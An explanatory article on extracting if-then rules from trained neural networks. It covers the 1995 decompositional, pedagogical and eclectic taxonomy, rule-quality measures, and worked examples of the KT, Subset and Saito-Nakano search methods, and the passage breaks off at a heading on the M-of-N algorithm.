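# Decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic methods for extracting rules from neural networks

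## What does it mean to extract a rule from a neural network?

Rule extraction translates what a trained neural network has learned into symbolic statements that a person can read, usually of the form "if these conditions hold, then the case belongs to this class". Researchers began working on it in the late 1980s, as neural networks were becoming a common tool for learning from examples, and within a few years they had developed many competing methods. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, sorted these methods by how much of the network's interior each one uses. Decompositional methods derive rules for individual units inside the network, pedagogical methods relate the network's outputs directly to its inputs, and eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

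### Units, weights and training

These networks consist of layers of simple processors called units. Each unit outputs a single number, its activation, usually between 0 and 1. The input layer holds the description of a case. A true-or-false feature takes one input unit, which outputs 1 for true and 0 for false; a feature with several possible values typically takes one unit per value. The output layer gives the answer, and there may be one or more layers of hidden units between the input and output layers. In a feedforward network, signals travel only from the inputs towards the outputs.

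Every connection has a weight, which may be positive or negative. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and compares the sum with its threshold:

net input = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ − threshold

In the simplest kind of unit, the activation is 1 if the net input is above zero and 0 otherwise. Networks that learn by the standard method need a smoother transfer function, most often the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−net input)). Its graph is an S-shaped curve. A net input of −3 gives an activation of about 0.05, a net input of 0 gives 0.5, and a net input of 5 gives 0.99. Many papers use the term "bias" instead of "threshold" for the same adjustable number, often with the opposite sign.

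The standard training method is backpropagation. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented it as a way to train hidden units. The weights start as small random numbers. A forward pass computes the network's output for each training example, and the error is half the sum of the squared differences between these outputs and the correct ones. A backward pass then applies the chain rule, layer by layer from the outputs back, to find how the error would change with each weight. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of sweeps through the data. The training examples specify only the outputs, so the hidden units come to respond to particular features as a by-product of reducing the error.

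Some tasks are impossible for a network without hidden units. One example in the 1986 paper is detecting whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence either way, so a network can't detect symmetry by adding up evidence from each input separately. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, the network found a solution with two hidden units. In each, the weights from mirror-image inputs were equal in size and opposite in sign. A symmetrical pattern therefore cancels to zero at both hidden units, so they stay off and the output unit comes on. Any other pattern leaves a remainder that switches on one of the hidden units, which suppresses the output.

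### Why the weights are hard to read

In that small network, a patient reader can work out the solution from the weights. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gave several reasons why this seldom works for other networks. A typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of weights and thresholds, each easy to understand alone but too many to understand together. The features also interact. In the symmetry network, turning on the first input can change the answer from "symmetrical" to "not symmetrical" or the reverse, depending on the state of the sixth, so the first input has no fixed effect of its own.

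The third obstacle is how hidden units encode information. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representations, in which each unit stands for one entity, with distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity over many units stands for an entity and each unit helps represent many entities. Backpropagation often produces distributed representations, so a hidden unit may not correspond to anything that an expert in the field has a name for.

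Sometimes a hidden unit does correspond to something intelligible. Rumelhart and colleagues trained another network on the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The network represented each person as a pattern over six hidden units. By inspecting the weights, they found that one unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. But they had made the weights decay slightly during training to make them easier to interpret, and they knew which features to look for because they had drawn the family trees themselves. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, reviewed this study and similar ones on sonar echoes and opening bids in bridge, all of which recovered something intelligible. Baron objected that each analysis was specific to its domain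 and provided no general procedure, and rules looked like a more general way to express the results.

### What the rules were for

One motive for extracting rules was to make networks easier to trust. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, called a trained network "essentially a 'black box'" and argued that it is hard to be confident in a system whose decisions nobody can explain. Craven gave medical diagnosis as the obvious example. Another motive was scientific discovery. A network that predicts well may have picked up a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed, but scientists can't use that relationship while it exists only as a table of weights.

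A more practical motive came from expert systems, programs that reason from a base of if-then rules. Engineers built those rule bases by questioning human experts, a step Baron described as the bottleneck. A network trained on past cases might supply rules instead, or repair existing ones. To repair an expert's rules, which might be incomplete or partly wrong, Towell and Shavlik translated them into a network and trained it on examples. They then needed a way to turn the corrected network back into rules.

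Other learning methods produce readable rules directly from data, so training a network first needs a justification. Craven argued that networks predict new cases better than rule-learning methods on some problems, and that few rule-learning methods could represent the solution to others, such as predicting sequences. Where neither advantage applies, the case for extraction is much weaker, except perhaps for someone who already has a network in use and wants to know what it does.

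### A unit with five inputs

Craven explained the notion of an extracted rule with a single unit that has five true-or-false inputs and a threshold of 9.

| Input | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The unit switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 9. The rule "if x1 and x2 and not-x5, then on" has three conditions, or antecedents. When they hold, x1 contributes 6, x2 contributes 4 and x5 contributes nothing, which makes 10. The rule leaves x3 and x4 open. x3 adds 4 if true and 0 if false, and x4 has a weight of zero, so the sum is either 10 or 14 and the unit is on in both cases. The thesis misprints the most that x3 and x4 can add as 6; Craven and Shavlik's *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* gives the correct figure of 4.

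A rule is valid if its conclusion holds for every input that satisfies its antecedents. To check validity in a single unit, one needs to test only the worst case, in which each input the rule doesn't mention is off if its weight is positive and on if its weight is negative.

Dropping not-x5 gives the shorter rule "if x1 and x2, then on". This leaves x5 open as well, and x5 can subtract 4, so the sum ranges from 6 to 14. The rule is wrong because when x1, x2 and x5 are true and x3 is false, the sum is 6 and the unit stays off. Dropping x2 instead also gives a range of 6 to 14, and dropping x1 gives 4 to 14. Removing any antecedent therefore makes the rule invalid, so the original rule is maximally general. By contrast, "if x1 and x2 and x3 and not-x5, then on" is valid but not maximally general, because it still holds without x3.

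The unit has exactly three maximally general rules for being on:

| Rule | Sum from the antecedents | What the other inputs can add | Range of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 and x3 | 14 | −4 to 0 | 10 to 14 |
| x1 and x2 and not-x5 | 10 | 0 to 4 | 10 to 14 |
| x1 and x3 and not-x5 | 10 | 0 to 4 | 10 to 14 |

Every rule must include x1, because the other inputs together reach at most 8. The three rules together cover exactly the 8 of 32 possible inputs that switch the unit on, so this description is exact. An exact description always exists when inputs and answers are discrete, because there are finitely many possible inputs and one could list them all. For a network with 50 inputs, such a list would be too long to be useful, and the number of candidate rules also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Craven therefore defined the task as producing a description that a person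 can understand and that closely approximates the network's behaviour.

In larger networks, an output unit with a logistic function gives a graded number, so the rules have to describe the network together with a decision procedure, such as "answer yes if the activation exceeds 0.5" or "choose the class whose output unit is most active". A valid rule describes what the network does, so if the network is wrong about a kind of case, the rule will be wrong about it too. Researchers therefore measure a rule set's agreement with the network (its fidelity) separately from its agreement with the correct answers (its accuracy).

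### Three ways to write the rules down

The rules in the table are conjunctive, meaning that each applies when all its antecedents are true. They are easy to read one at a time, but they can hide a pattern that they share. All three require x1 and two of the same three conditions. Each of these conditions (x2 true, x3 true or x5 false) raises the unit's input by 4, and any two are enough to turn the unit on once x1 is true. One rule can therefore replace the table: the unit is on if x1 is true and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not-x5} are true.

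The second half of that statement is an M-of-N condition, which holds when at least M of its N listed antecedents are true. Towell and Shavlik noticed the form while looking at long lists of conjunctive rules. In their illustration, a unit has three links with the same positive weight and a fourth with the corresponding negative weight, and "3 of {B, C, D, not-E}" replaces four conjunctive rules. The saving grows quickly, since a 5-of-10 rule replaces 252 conjunctions. M-of-N rules lose no expressive power, because a rule is an ordinary "and" when M equals N and an "or" when M is 1.

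A decision tree arranges the conditions as a branching series of tests. A case starts at the root, follows the branch that matches the result of each test, and receives the class written at the leaf it reaches. For Craven's unit, the root could test x1. The class is "off" if x1 is false, and otherwise depends on further tests of x2, x3 and x5. With one input per test, this tree needs six tests and seven leaves. If a test may itself be an M-of-N condition, two tests are enough, x1 and then 2 of {x2, x3, not-x5}. Each path from the root to a leaf can be read as a conjunctive rule, so a tree is also a rule set in which exactly one rule applies to each case. Programs that learn trees from data build them from the root down, choosing at each point the test that best separates the classes among the examples that reach it.

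None of these forms suits every function. The symmetry detector is easy to describe in words, but a conjunctive description needs eight rules, each with all six inputs, because eight of the 64 patterns are symmetrical and changing any one input breaks the symmetry.

### What changes with hidden units

One response to a network with hidden units is to treat each hidden and output unit as Craven's unit was treated above, and then to chain the results. In Craven's illustration a network has five inputs, three hidden units h1, h2 and h3, and one output y. The rules for the separate units are:

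- y is on if h1 or h2 or h3 is on
- h1 is on if x1 and x2
- h2 is on if x2 and x3 and x4
- h3 is on if x5

Each step is a small problem about one unit. This simplification depends on an assumption, stated by Towell and Shavlik, that every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off. Suppose a logistic hidden unit has a net input of 1. Its activation is 0.73, so through a weight of 4 it sends 2.9 to the next unit. The chained rules treat the hidden unit as fully on and so use 4. If the next unit needs at least 3 to turn on, the rules predict "on" but the network gives "off". Towell and Shavlik considered the assumption mild because making the logistic curve steeper pushes activations towards 0 and 1. Craven replied in effect that hidden units in ordinary trained networks often do use the values in between, and steepening the curve doesn't help someone who is given a network that is already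 trained. Chained rules also contain terms such as h2, which a reader can understand only if that hidden unit represents something on its own, and in a distributed representation it may not.

The other response is to leave the hidden units out of the rules and relate the output directly to the inputs: y is on if x1 and x2, or if x2 and x3 and x4, or if x5. These rules use only the terms of the problem, but they are harder to verify. In a single unit, the sign of a weight shows whether an input raises or lowers the output, so the worst case is easy to identify. In a whole network, the same input may raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another, so no single weight determines its overall effect. Craven called the chained rules local and the direct ones global. This distinction corresponds closely to the one Andrews and colleagues drew between decompositional and pedagogical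 methods.

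## How did the 1995 taxonomy sort the methods?

By 1995 researchers had published about a dozen methods for extracting rules from a network, beginning with Saito and Nakano's work on medical diagnosis in 1988, but they had no agreed way to compare them. That December, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle of the Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane proposed one in a survey in *Knowledge-Based Systems*. Each of them had helped develop at least one of the competing methods, so they weren't neutral.

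Besides rule extraction, Andrews and colleagues covered ways of putting knowledge into a network before training and ways of using a network to refine existing rules. Towell and Shavlik's work on repairing an expert's rules involved all three. Andrews and colleagues also cited work on fuzzy control systems and on recurrent networks, which have feedback connections. Researchers were extracting finite-state automata (diagrams of states and the transitions between them) from recurrent networks, rather than if-then rules.

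Papers of the period reported their results so unevenly that readers could seldom tell which method worked better. Corbett-Clark (1998) noted several such gaps in *Explanation from Neural Networks*. Fu compared an algorithm called KT with C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, on three data sets, but gave the number of extracted rules for only one. Abe and colleagues simplified a network that recognised numbers and reported its accuracy, but did not report how well the result explained anything. *The truth is in there* (1997) argued that ideas could not spread through the field systematically without a rigorous taxonomy. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) later wrote in *The truth will come to light* that the purpose of the 1995 scheme, which they called the ADT taxonomy after its authors' initials, was systematic comparison.

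The taxonomy has five dimensions: the expressive power of the rules, the translucency of the method, its portability, the quality of the rules, and the complexity of the algorithm. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) restated them in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review of 89 papers. Duch's summary in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* lists six items. It replaces portability with specialised training schemes and adds the treatment of linguistic variables (terms such as "high" or "low").

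### Expressive power, portability and cost

Expressive power is the range of statements that the rules can make. Besides conjunctive and M-of-N rules, a method might produce fuzzy rules, in which a condition such as "the temperature is high" can be partly true, or oblique rules, whose conditions are inequalities on weighted sums of several inputs.

Craven's five-input unit shows why a more expressive rule language isn't always better. Three conjunctive rules describe the unit exactly. A single oblique rule also does so, with the unit on if 6x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 − 4x5 exceeds 9, but this short rule only repeats the weights. A language can also be too weak. Corbett-Clark argued that rules with a separate range for each input are "intrinsically poor" at describing networks' class boundaries, which often slant across several inputs. His thesis gives the example of a method by Filer and Austin that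 covers each class with rectangular boxes. On a problem with two inputs and 49 examples, the method needed 947 rules to reach 88% accuracy, while the network itself reached 96%.

Portability is the extent to which a method works on networks that were not built or trained for extraction. RULEX, which Andrews developed with Geva, has low portability because it applies only to a special kind of network, in which the hidden units respond to limited ranges of the inputs. Sestito and Dillon's BRAINNE can start from an ordinary network, but it adds a new input for each output and then retrains the network. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented a year after the survey in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, is at the other extreme. It needs only the network's outputs for given inputs, so the type of unit and the training method don't matter.

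The complexity dimension concerns how much computation an algorithm needs, and in particular how fast that amount grows with the size of the problem. The Subset algorithm examines combinations of the weights coming into a unit. A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ such combinations, or about a thousand for 10 inputs and a million for 20. Krishnan's 1996 method, COMBO, sorts the weights to search more efficiently, but the search is still exhaustive and the computation still grows exponentially.

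Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, avoided an exhaustive search by treating extraction as a learning problem. They gave the network chosen inputs and learned rules from its outputs. In a test on recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, this took about a tenth as many operations as exhaustive search. But the test used networks without hidden units, because exhaustive search would otherwise have been too slow.

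### Four measures of rule quality

The survey divides rule quality into accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Accuracy is the share of cases on which the rules give the correct answer, and fidelity is the share on which they give the same answer as the network. Researchers normally measure both on cases kept out of training.

Suppose a network that sorts cases into two classes is right on 180 of 200 test cases, and the rules agree with it on 190, a fidelity of 95%. If the network is right in 7 of the 10 disagreements, the rules must be right in the other 3, because there are only two classes. The rules are then right on 176 cases, an accuracy of 88%, compared with 90% for the network.

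The two accuracies can differ by at most the share of cases on which the rules and the network disagree, here 5 percentage points. Rules with high fidelity are therefore about as accurate as the network. But rules can match the network's accuracy and still have low fidelity. If both are 90% accurate but err on entirely different cases, they agree on only 80% of cases.

In *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), Ras, van Gerven and Haselager called fidelity arguably the most important property of an explanation, since an explanation that departs from the network's behaviour can't be a valid account of it. But a fidelity figure should be compared with a baseline. Craven's unit is off for 24 of its 32 possible inputs, so the useless rule "always off" has a fidelity of 75%. The rule "on if x1 and x2, otherwise off" is wrong for four inputs, so its fidelity is 87.5%.

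*Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) reports that the survey counts extraction as consistent if the rules from different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way. These sessions usually produce different networks, even on the same data, because backpropagation starts from random weights.

A low score on this measure isn't necessarily the fault of the extraction method. If two networks disagree on 8% of the test cases, perfectly faithful rules will disagree on the same 8%. A high score can also mislead, because the measure compares only the rules' answers, not their wording. If two symptoms always occur together in the test cases, two rule sets can be perfectly consistent even though one mentions only the first symptom and the other only the second. That would matter to a scientist who hoped to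 use the rules to decide which symptom to investigate.

Comprehensibility is the hardest of the four to measure. In practice, researchers count the rules and the antecedents in each rule. These counts are easy to compare, but they don't measure whether a reader understands the terms. A two-antecedent rule about hidden units h1 and h2 scores well even if nobody knows what h1 and h2 represent.

The measures also conflict. Filer and Austin's method needed roughly 2,000 rules to come close to the network's accuracy on a second problem, which had four inputs and three classes. Cutting the set to about 60 rules lowered accuracy by about 20%.

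*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) criticised the taxonomy for having overlapping dimensions, such as expressive power and rule quality. Craven's unit is an example of this overlap. Describing it exactly takes nine antecedents in conjunctive form, but only four conditions if the language allows M-of-N expressions, so the choice of language alone changes the comprehensibility score. The criticism is fair because the dimensions are supposed to be separate, though anyone choosing a method would still want to know both what kind of rules it produces and how good they are.

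### Decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic

The field's three classes of methods are based on translucency, the degree to which a method uses the network's internals. A decompositional method extracts rules for each hidden and output unit, then combines them into rules that link inputs to outputs.

A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and produces rules written only in terms of inputs and outputs. The name fits Craven and Shavlik's earlier framing of the task, in which the network is a teacher and the function it computes is the thing to learn.

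The survey, as quoted by Ras and colleagues, defines eclectic techniques as those that use knowledge of the network's architecture or weights "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm". The algorithm still learns from inputs and outputs, but information from inside the network guides it, for example by showing which inputs matter most.

The class names probably come from the survey. Ras and colleagues credit Craven and Shavlik with introducing the pedagogical approach and Andrews and colleagues with naming it. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) attributes the label "decompositional" to Craven and Shavlik. But Craven called the two main approaches "local" and "global" in a 1996 thesis, which would be odd if Craven had already helped coin other names for them. Corbett-Clark described the taxonomy as an extension of Craven and Shavlik's 1994 paper, which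 suggests that the survey relabelled an existing distinction.

Applying the definitions to the main methods available in 1995 gives these classes:

| Method | What it uses | Class |
|---|---|---|
| KT | Weights into each hidden and output unit | Decompositional |
| Subset | Combinations of weights into each hidden and output unit | Decompositional |
| M-of-N algorithm | Groups of similar weights into each hidden and output unit | Decompositional |
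| RuleNet | Weights into each hidden unit, compared with templates for possible rules | Decompositional |
| RULEX | The range of inputs to which each hidden unit responds | Decompositional |
| Saito and Nakano's method | Changes in the output as inputs are on or off | Pedagogical |
| Craven and Shavlik's learning method | The network's answers to chosen cases | Pedagogical |
| RULENEG | Changes in the network's answer when one input at a time is reversed | Pedagogical |
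| Validity interval analysis | Ranges of activation across the whole network, as a test of rules from inputs to outputs | Pedagogical |
| DEDEC | Weights to rank the inputs, then a symbolic learner | Eclectic |

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, who wrote the survey, worked on methods in all three classes. Andrews worked on RULEX, Diederich on RULENEG, and Tickle and Diederich on DEDEC. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* introduced validity interval analysis, the method that fits its class least well. Its rules relate inputs directly to outputs, but it uses the network's weights to check them. Corbett-Clark put it in a separate "functional" class.

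### Translucency and the quality of the rules

Researchers soon favoured translucency over the other four dimensions. Corbett-Clark observed in 1998 that they had rarely adopted the others, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that later surveys mainly sorted methods into the three classes. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* gives as one reason that translucency defines the approach an algorithm takes. It does not measure how good the resulting rules are, though readers can easily mistake the scale for a ranking.

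Methods from different classes can produce identical rules. For Craven's unit, a decompositional method would use the weights to find which input combinations exceed the threshold. A pedagogical method could record the unit's output for all 32 possible inputs and simplify the list. Both could arrive at the same three conjunctive rules, with the same fidelity and length.

Examining a network more closely does not guarantee rules that match it better. Most decompositional methods treat each unit as either on or off, which introduces errors into the rules. Corbett-Clark found one exception, a 1997 method by Setiono that groups each hidden unit's activations into several discrete values and checks performance on the training data as it does so. When applied to finding splice junctions (boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out), it produced 16 rules that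 were as accurate as the network. A preliminary step that reduced the network from 1,220 weights to 16 contributed much to this result. A method without that step would still be classed as decompositional but could produce far longer rules.

Pedagogical methods also differ in how far they guarantee that their rules match the network. Validity interval analysis accepts a rule only if it can prove that the rule holds for every input the rule covers. TREPAN builds its tree from a sample of the network's answers, so a branch may be wrong about cases outside the sample. However, proven rules may be too specific or too numerous to read.

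Translucency affects what the rules can describe. Two networks may give the same answer to every possible input and still have quite different hidden units. A decompositional method can describe that difference, but a purely pedagogical method can't, because it uses only the networks' answers.

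## How do KT and Subset find rules in one unit's weights?

KT and Subset, among the first decompositional methods, treat every unit as fully on or fully off. For each unit, they search for sets of conditions that keep the weighted sum above the threshold whatever values the other inputs take. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call the general approach "explore & test". It starts from the most general rule, which has no antecedents, and adds antecedents until the rule holds.

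### Searching the five-input unit by hand

The five-input unit from earlier has weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a threshold of 9. Requiring an input with a positive weight to be false, or one with a negative weight to be true, never helps turn the unit on, and x4 has no effect because its weight is 0. The only antecedents worth trying in a rule for "on" are therefore x1, x2, x3 and not-x5.

With no antecedents, the worst case is that x5 is on and the other inputs are off, for a sum of −4. Requiring x1 raises the worst case by 6, and each of the other three antecedents raises it by 4. The search looks for sets of antecedents that raise the worst case above 9, starting with the smallest sets and the largest weights.

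| Antecedents tried | Worst-case sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | Fails |
| x1 | 2 | Fails, so every other single antecedent fails too |
| x1 and x2 | 6 | Fails, so every other pair fails too |
| x1 and x2 and x3 | 10 | Rule |
| x1 and x2 and not-x5 | 10 | Rule |
| x1 and x3 and not-x5 | 10 | Rule |
| x2 and x3 and not-x5 | 8 | Fails |

The only set left contains all four antecedents, and it would just narrow a rule the search has already found. Seven tests have therefore settled all 16 possible sets. Most of the reduction in tests comes from trying the largest weights first. Craven explained that if the input with the largest weight can't turn the unit on alone, no other single input can, and the same reasoning applies to the strongest pair.

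### How fast the search grows

A conjunctive rule can require an input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out. With n inputs there are therefore 3ⁿ possible rules, or 243 for five inputs. Knowing the signs of the weights removes one of the three options for each input and leaves 2ⁿ, or 32. (The hand search had only 16 because x4 has a weight of zero.)

Fifty inputs is a modest number for a real problem. Searching 3⁵⁰ or even 2⁵⁰ candidate rules is impractical, so most early methods set a depth limit, a maximum number of antecedents per rule. The table gives the number of candidate rules for 50 inputs.

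| Maximum number of antecedents | Signs unknown | Signs known |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,801 | 20,876 |
| 5 | 72 million | 2.4 million |
| 10 | 12 trillion | 13 billion |
| No limit | 7 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

At a million candidates a second, the full search would take about 23 billion years without the signs and 36 years with them.

Ordering the weights helps less than the small example suggests. Craven cites a 1994 result by Sethi and Yoo that an ordered search visits on the order of √(2n/π) × 2ⁿ/n sets. For 50 inputs that is about a ninth of 2ⁿ, which would cut the 36 years to roughly four. Adding four more inputs would multiply 2ⁿ by 16, more than canceling the gain. *Computationally Efficient Heuristics for If-Then Rule Extraction from Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2000) reports that ordering the inputs greatly reduces the search for valid, general rules in single units.

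No search order can remove the exponential growth, because the list of rules can be exponentially long. Suppose a unit has 50 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 24.5. The unit turns on when at least 25 inputs are true, so every choice of 25 inputs is a separate maximally general rule. There are about 126 trillion of these rules, and even a program that found each one without a failed test would have to write them all out.

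Small weights can also greatly increase the number of rules. The five-input unit is unusually simple, since training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero. Suppose the unit had 20 more inputs, each with a weight of −0.1. The rule "x1 and x2 and not-x5" gives a sum of 10, only 1 above the threshold, so the unit would turn off if ten of the new inputs were true. To stay valid, the rule must require at least 11 of the 20 to be false. There are 167,960 ways to choose those 11, so one rule with three antecedents becomes 167,960 rules with 14 antecedents each.

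*Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) notes that KT takes exponential time and does not suit deep networks, and credits Tsukimoto with a polynomial-time improvement in 2000. A method that always runs in polynomial time can't produce every maximally general conjunctive rule, because the lists above can be too long. It has to approximate the rules or write them in another form. In a network with hidden units, even deciding whether any input switches the output on is NP-hard (no polynomial-time method is known), because threshold units can compute "and", "or" and "not", so a network can encode any logical formula.

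### Saito and Nakano's test of a rule

The method in *Medical diagnostic expert system based on PDP model* (Saito and Nakano, 1988) is older than KT and Subset. (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, was a name for neural networks at the time.) Towell and Shavlik considered it fundamentally similar to Subset, although it tests rules on the whole network instead of on one unit. With hidden units, the signs of the weights no longer eliminate any combinations of inputs, so the search covers all 3ⁿ.

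Saito and Nakano reduced that number in two ways. They set separate limits on how many antecedents could require an input to be true and how many could require one to be false. They also considered only combinations that occurred in the training examples. If no training example had both x1 and x2 true, the search skipped "x1 and x2" and every longer rule containing it. This greatly shortens the search and keeps the rules close to real cases. But the rules can't show what the network would do with an unfamiliar combination, which a doctor deciding whether to trust the network might well want to know.

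As Craven describes it, the method tests a candidate rule by running the network twice. For the first run, it assigns 1 to the inputs that the rule requires to be true and 0 to all the others. For the second, it changes the inputs that the rule requires to be false from 0 to 1. It accepts the rule if the network gives the class in question on the first run but not on the second.

On the five-input unit, "x1 and x2 and not-x5" passes because the sum is 10 on the first run, which turns the unit on, and 6 on the second, which leaves it off. The second run rejects conditions that make no difference. "x1 and x2 and x3 and not-x5" fails because the sums are 14 and 10, so the unit is on both times.

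The test can also accept rules that don't hold for the network. For example, a unit might have a threshold of 9, a weight of 10 on x1, and weights of −2 on x2, x3 and x4. If any one of x2, x3 and x4 is true, the unit is off, so the only maximally general rule for "on" is "x1 and not-x2 and not-x3 and not-x4". A search limited to two negated antecedents can't reach this rule, but "x1 and not-x2 and not-x3" passes the test with sums of 10 and 6. When x4 is true, the sum is 8 and the unit is off, so the accepted rule is wrong for half the inputs it covers.

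Craven, who gives an example of the same form, attributes such errors to the limit on negated antecedents. The limit does prevent the search from finding the correct rule, but the test also seems to be at fault. It sets every input that the rule doesn't mention to 0, which is the best case instead of the worst for an input with a negative weight. Raising the limit to three would let the search find the correct rule, but "x1 and not-x2 and not-x3" would still pass the test. Gallant's 1993 method used a stricter test that accepts only valid rules.

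### KT

Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, introduced KT, short for Knowledgetron. It analyses each hidden and output unit separately, so it can use the signs of the weights. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, describe the search for rules that turn a unit on:

1. Divide the inputs into those with positive weights and those with negative weights.
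2. Find every combination of positive inputs that would bring the activation above a chosen cut-off if all the negative inputs were off.
3. For each of these combinations, turn on all the negative inputs, then find which of them must be off for the activation to stay above the cut-off.
4. Write a rule that requires the chosen positive inputs to be true and the chosen negative inputs to be false.

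For the five-input unit, with a cut-off equivalent to a sum of 9, step 2 finds {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x1, x2, x3}. Turning on x5 in step 3 lowers the first two sums from 10 to 6, so those combinations also require not-x5. It lowers the third sum from 14 to 10, which is still above the cut-off. These are the same three rules as before.

KT also produces disconfirming rules, which give conditions for a unit to be off. The search works the other way round, starting with the negative inputs. The five-input unit has four maximally general disconfirming rules:

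- off if not-x1
- off if not-x2 and not-x3
- off if not-x2 and x5
- off if not-x3 and x5

In a network with hidden units, KT needs both confirming and disconfirming rules because it extracts rules layer by layer and then rewrites them in terms of the inputs. Suppose an output unit is on if h1 is on and h2 is off. KT must replace "h2 is off" with the conditions that turn h2 off, which only disconfirming rules provide. Rewriting can also increase the number of rules. If three rules give conditions for h1 being on and four give conditions for h2 being off, there are 12 combinations to consider, though some may be contradictory or repeat others.

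Fu also limited the number of antecedents, and the main danger of doing so in KT is missing rules. On the five-input unit, KT with a limit of two would find all four disconfirming rules but none of the confirming ones, which need three antecedents each. Someone who looked only at confirming rules would see none and might conclude that the unit never comes on. The disconfirming rules allow a better guess, since this unit is on in every case they don't cover. In a larger unit, though, a case that no rule covers could be one where the unit is on, or one where it is off but the disconfirming rule has too many antecedents for KT to find.

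The cut-off can also leave some inputs that no rule covers. Suppose the five-input unit has a logistic transfer function, and KT counts it as on above 0.9 and off below 0.1. A sum of 10 is 1 above the threshold and gives an activation of 0.73, while a sum of 8 gives 0.27. Eight of the 32 possible inputs produce one of these two sums, so no rule could cover them. They include six of the eight inputs that turn the original unit on. Making the curve five times as steep would move the two activations to 0.99 and 0.01, and rules could then cover all these inputs. Craven notes that Fu used transfer functions with a steep slope. The problem also affects later work. *Uncertainty of Rules Extracted from Artificial Neural Networks*, which uses an ordered search, found that rules became less accurate when hidden units had activations well away from both 0 and 1.

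Fu reported success using KT to detect wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, with infrared sensors. *Rule generation from neural networks* (1994) later proved that its algorithm for interpreting a network is sound, meaning that the rules it derives follow from the network. It also reports that these rules performed better than decision trees on noisy data, which supports training a network first when the data are unreliable. Soundness does not guarantee completeness, so a sound method may still miss rules because of a depth limit.

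### Subset

Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version of this search, Subset, as a "straw man" for comparison with their M-of-N algorithm, although they regarded such searches as the best published methods of the time. The simplest version tests each connection alone, then every pair, and so on, then deletes any rule that a more general one makes unnecessary.

The version used in the experiments searches the positive and negative weights separately. For each hidden and output unit, it first looks for sets of inputs with positive weights that add up to more than the threshold. For each of these sets, it then looks for the smallest sets of inputs with negative weights that would cancel the surplus. KT finds which negatively weighted inputs must be off, whereas Subset finds which combinations of them would keep the unit from activating.

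In the five-input unit, {x1, x2} has a sum of 10 and a surplus of 1. x5 subtracts 4, so it blocks this set and also {x1, x3}. {x1, x2, x3} has a surplus of 5, which x5 can't cancel, so this set needs no exception. Subset must therefore keep searching after it finds {x1, x2}, since a larger positive set may still activate the unit when a negative input blocks a smaller one.

When several combinations can block a unit, Subset gives them a shared label. Take a unit with a threshold of 9 in which x1 has a weight of 14 and x2, x3 and x4 each have a weight of −3. With x1 on, the surplus is 5, so one negative input can't turn the unit off but any two can. Subset writes four rules, with Z as a newly invented term:

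- Z if x2 and x3
- Z if x2 and x4
- Z if x3 and x4
- on if x1 and not Z

Towell and Shavlik objected to setting a depth limit in advance, because a limit that works on one problem may be wrong for another, and some problems appear to need long rules. Judging by the expert's original rules for one of their two molecular-biology problems, even the lowest safe limit might mean examining more than 100,000 sets. They instead capped the number of positive sets the search could return for each unit, and the number of blocking sets for each positive set. Within those caps they used branch and bound, which abandons a group of candidates once it is clear that none can succeed. In the five-input unit, the positive weights without x1 add up to only 8, so the search can discard every positive set that leaves out x1.

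The two caps produce different errors. If the search stops before finding every positive set, some rules are missing, and the extracted rules predict "off" in cases where the unit is on. If it misses a blocking set, they predict "on" in cases where the unit is off. If the cap in the last example were two, Subset might leave out "Z if x3 and x4". The remaining rules would then predict "on" when x1, x3 and x4 are true and x2 is false, although the sum is 8 and the unit is off. Subset can therefore produce false rules, as Saito and Nakano's method can, even though it examines the weights directly.

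Towell and Shavlik chose caps that gave about 300 rules for each problem, and said that matching the network more closely would generally take many more. They noted that many handwritten expert systems were larger, so 300 rules were at least potentially manageable. That comparison makes Subset's rules seem more manageable than they are, because experts choose the terms in a handwritten system, whereas a label such as Z stands only for a list of exceptions. The rules were also less accurate than those from the M-of-N algorithm.

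## How does the M-of-N algorithm avoid the search, and how good were its rules?

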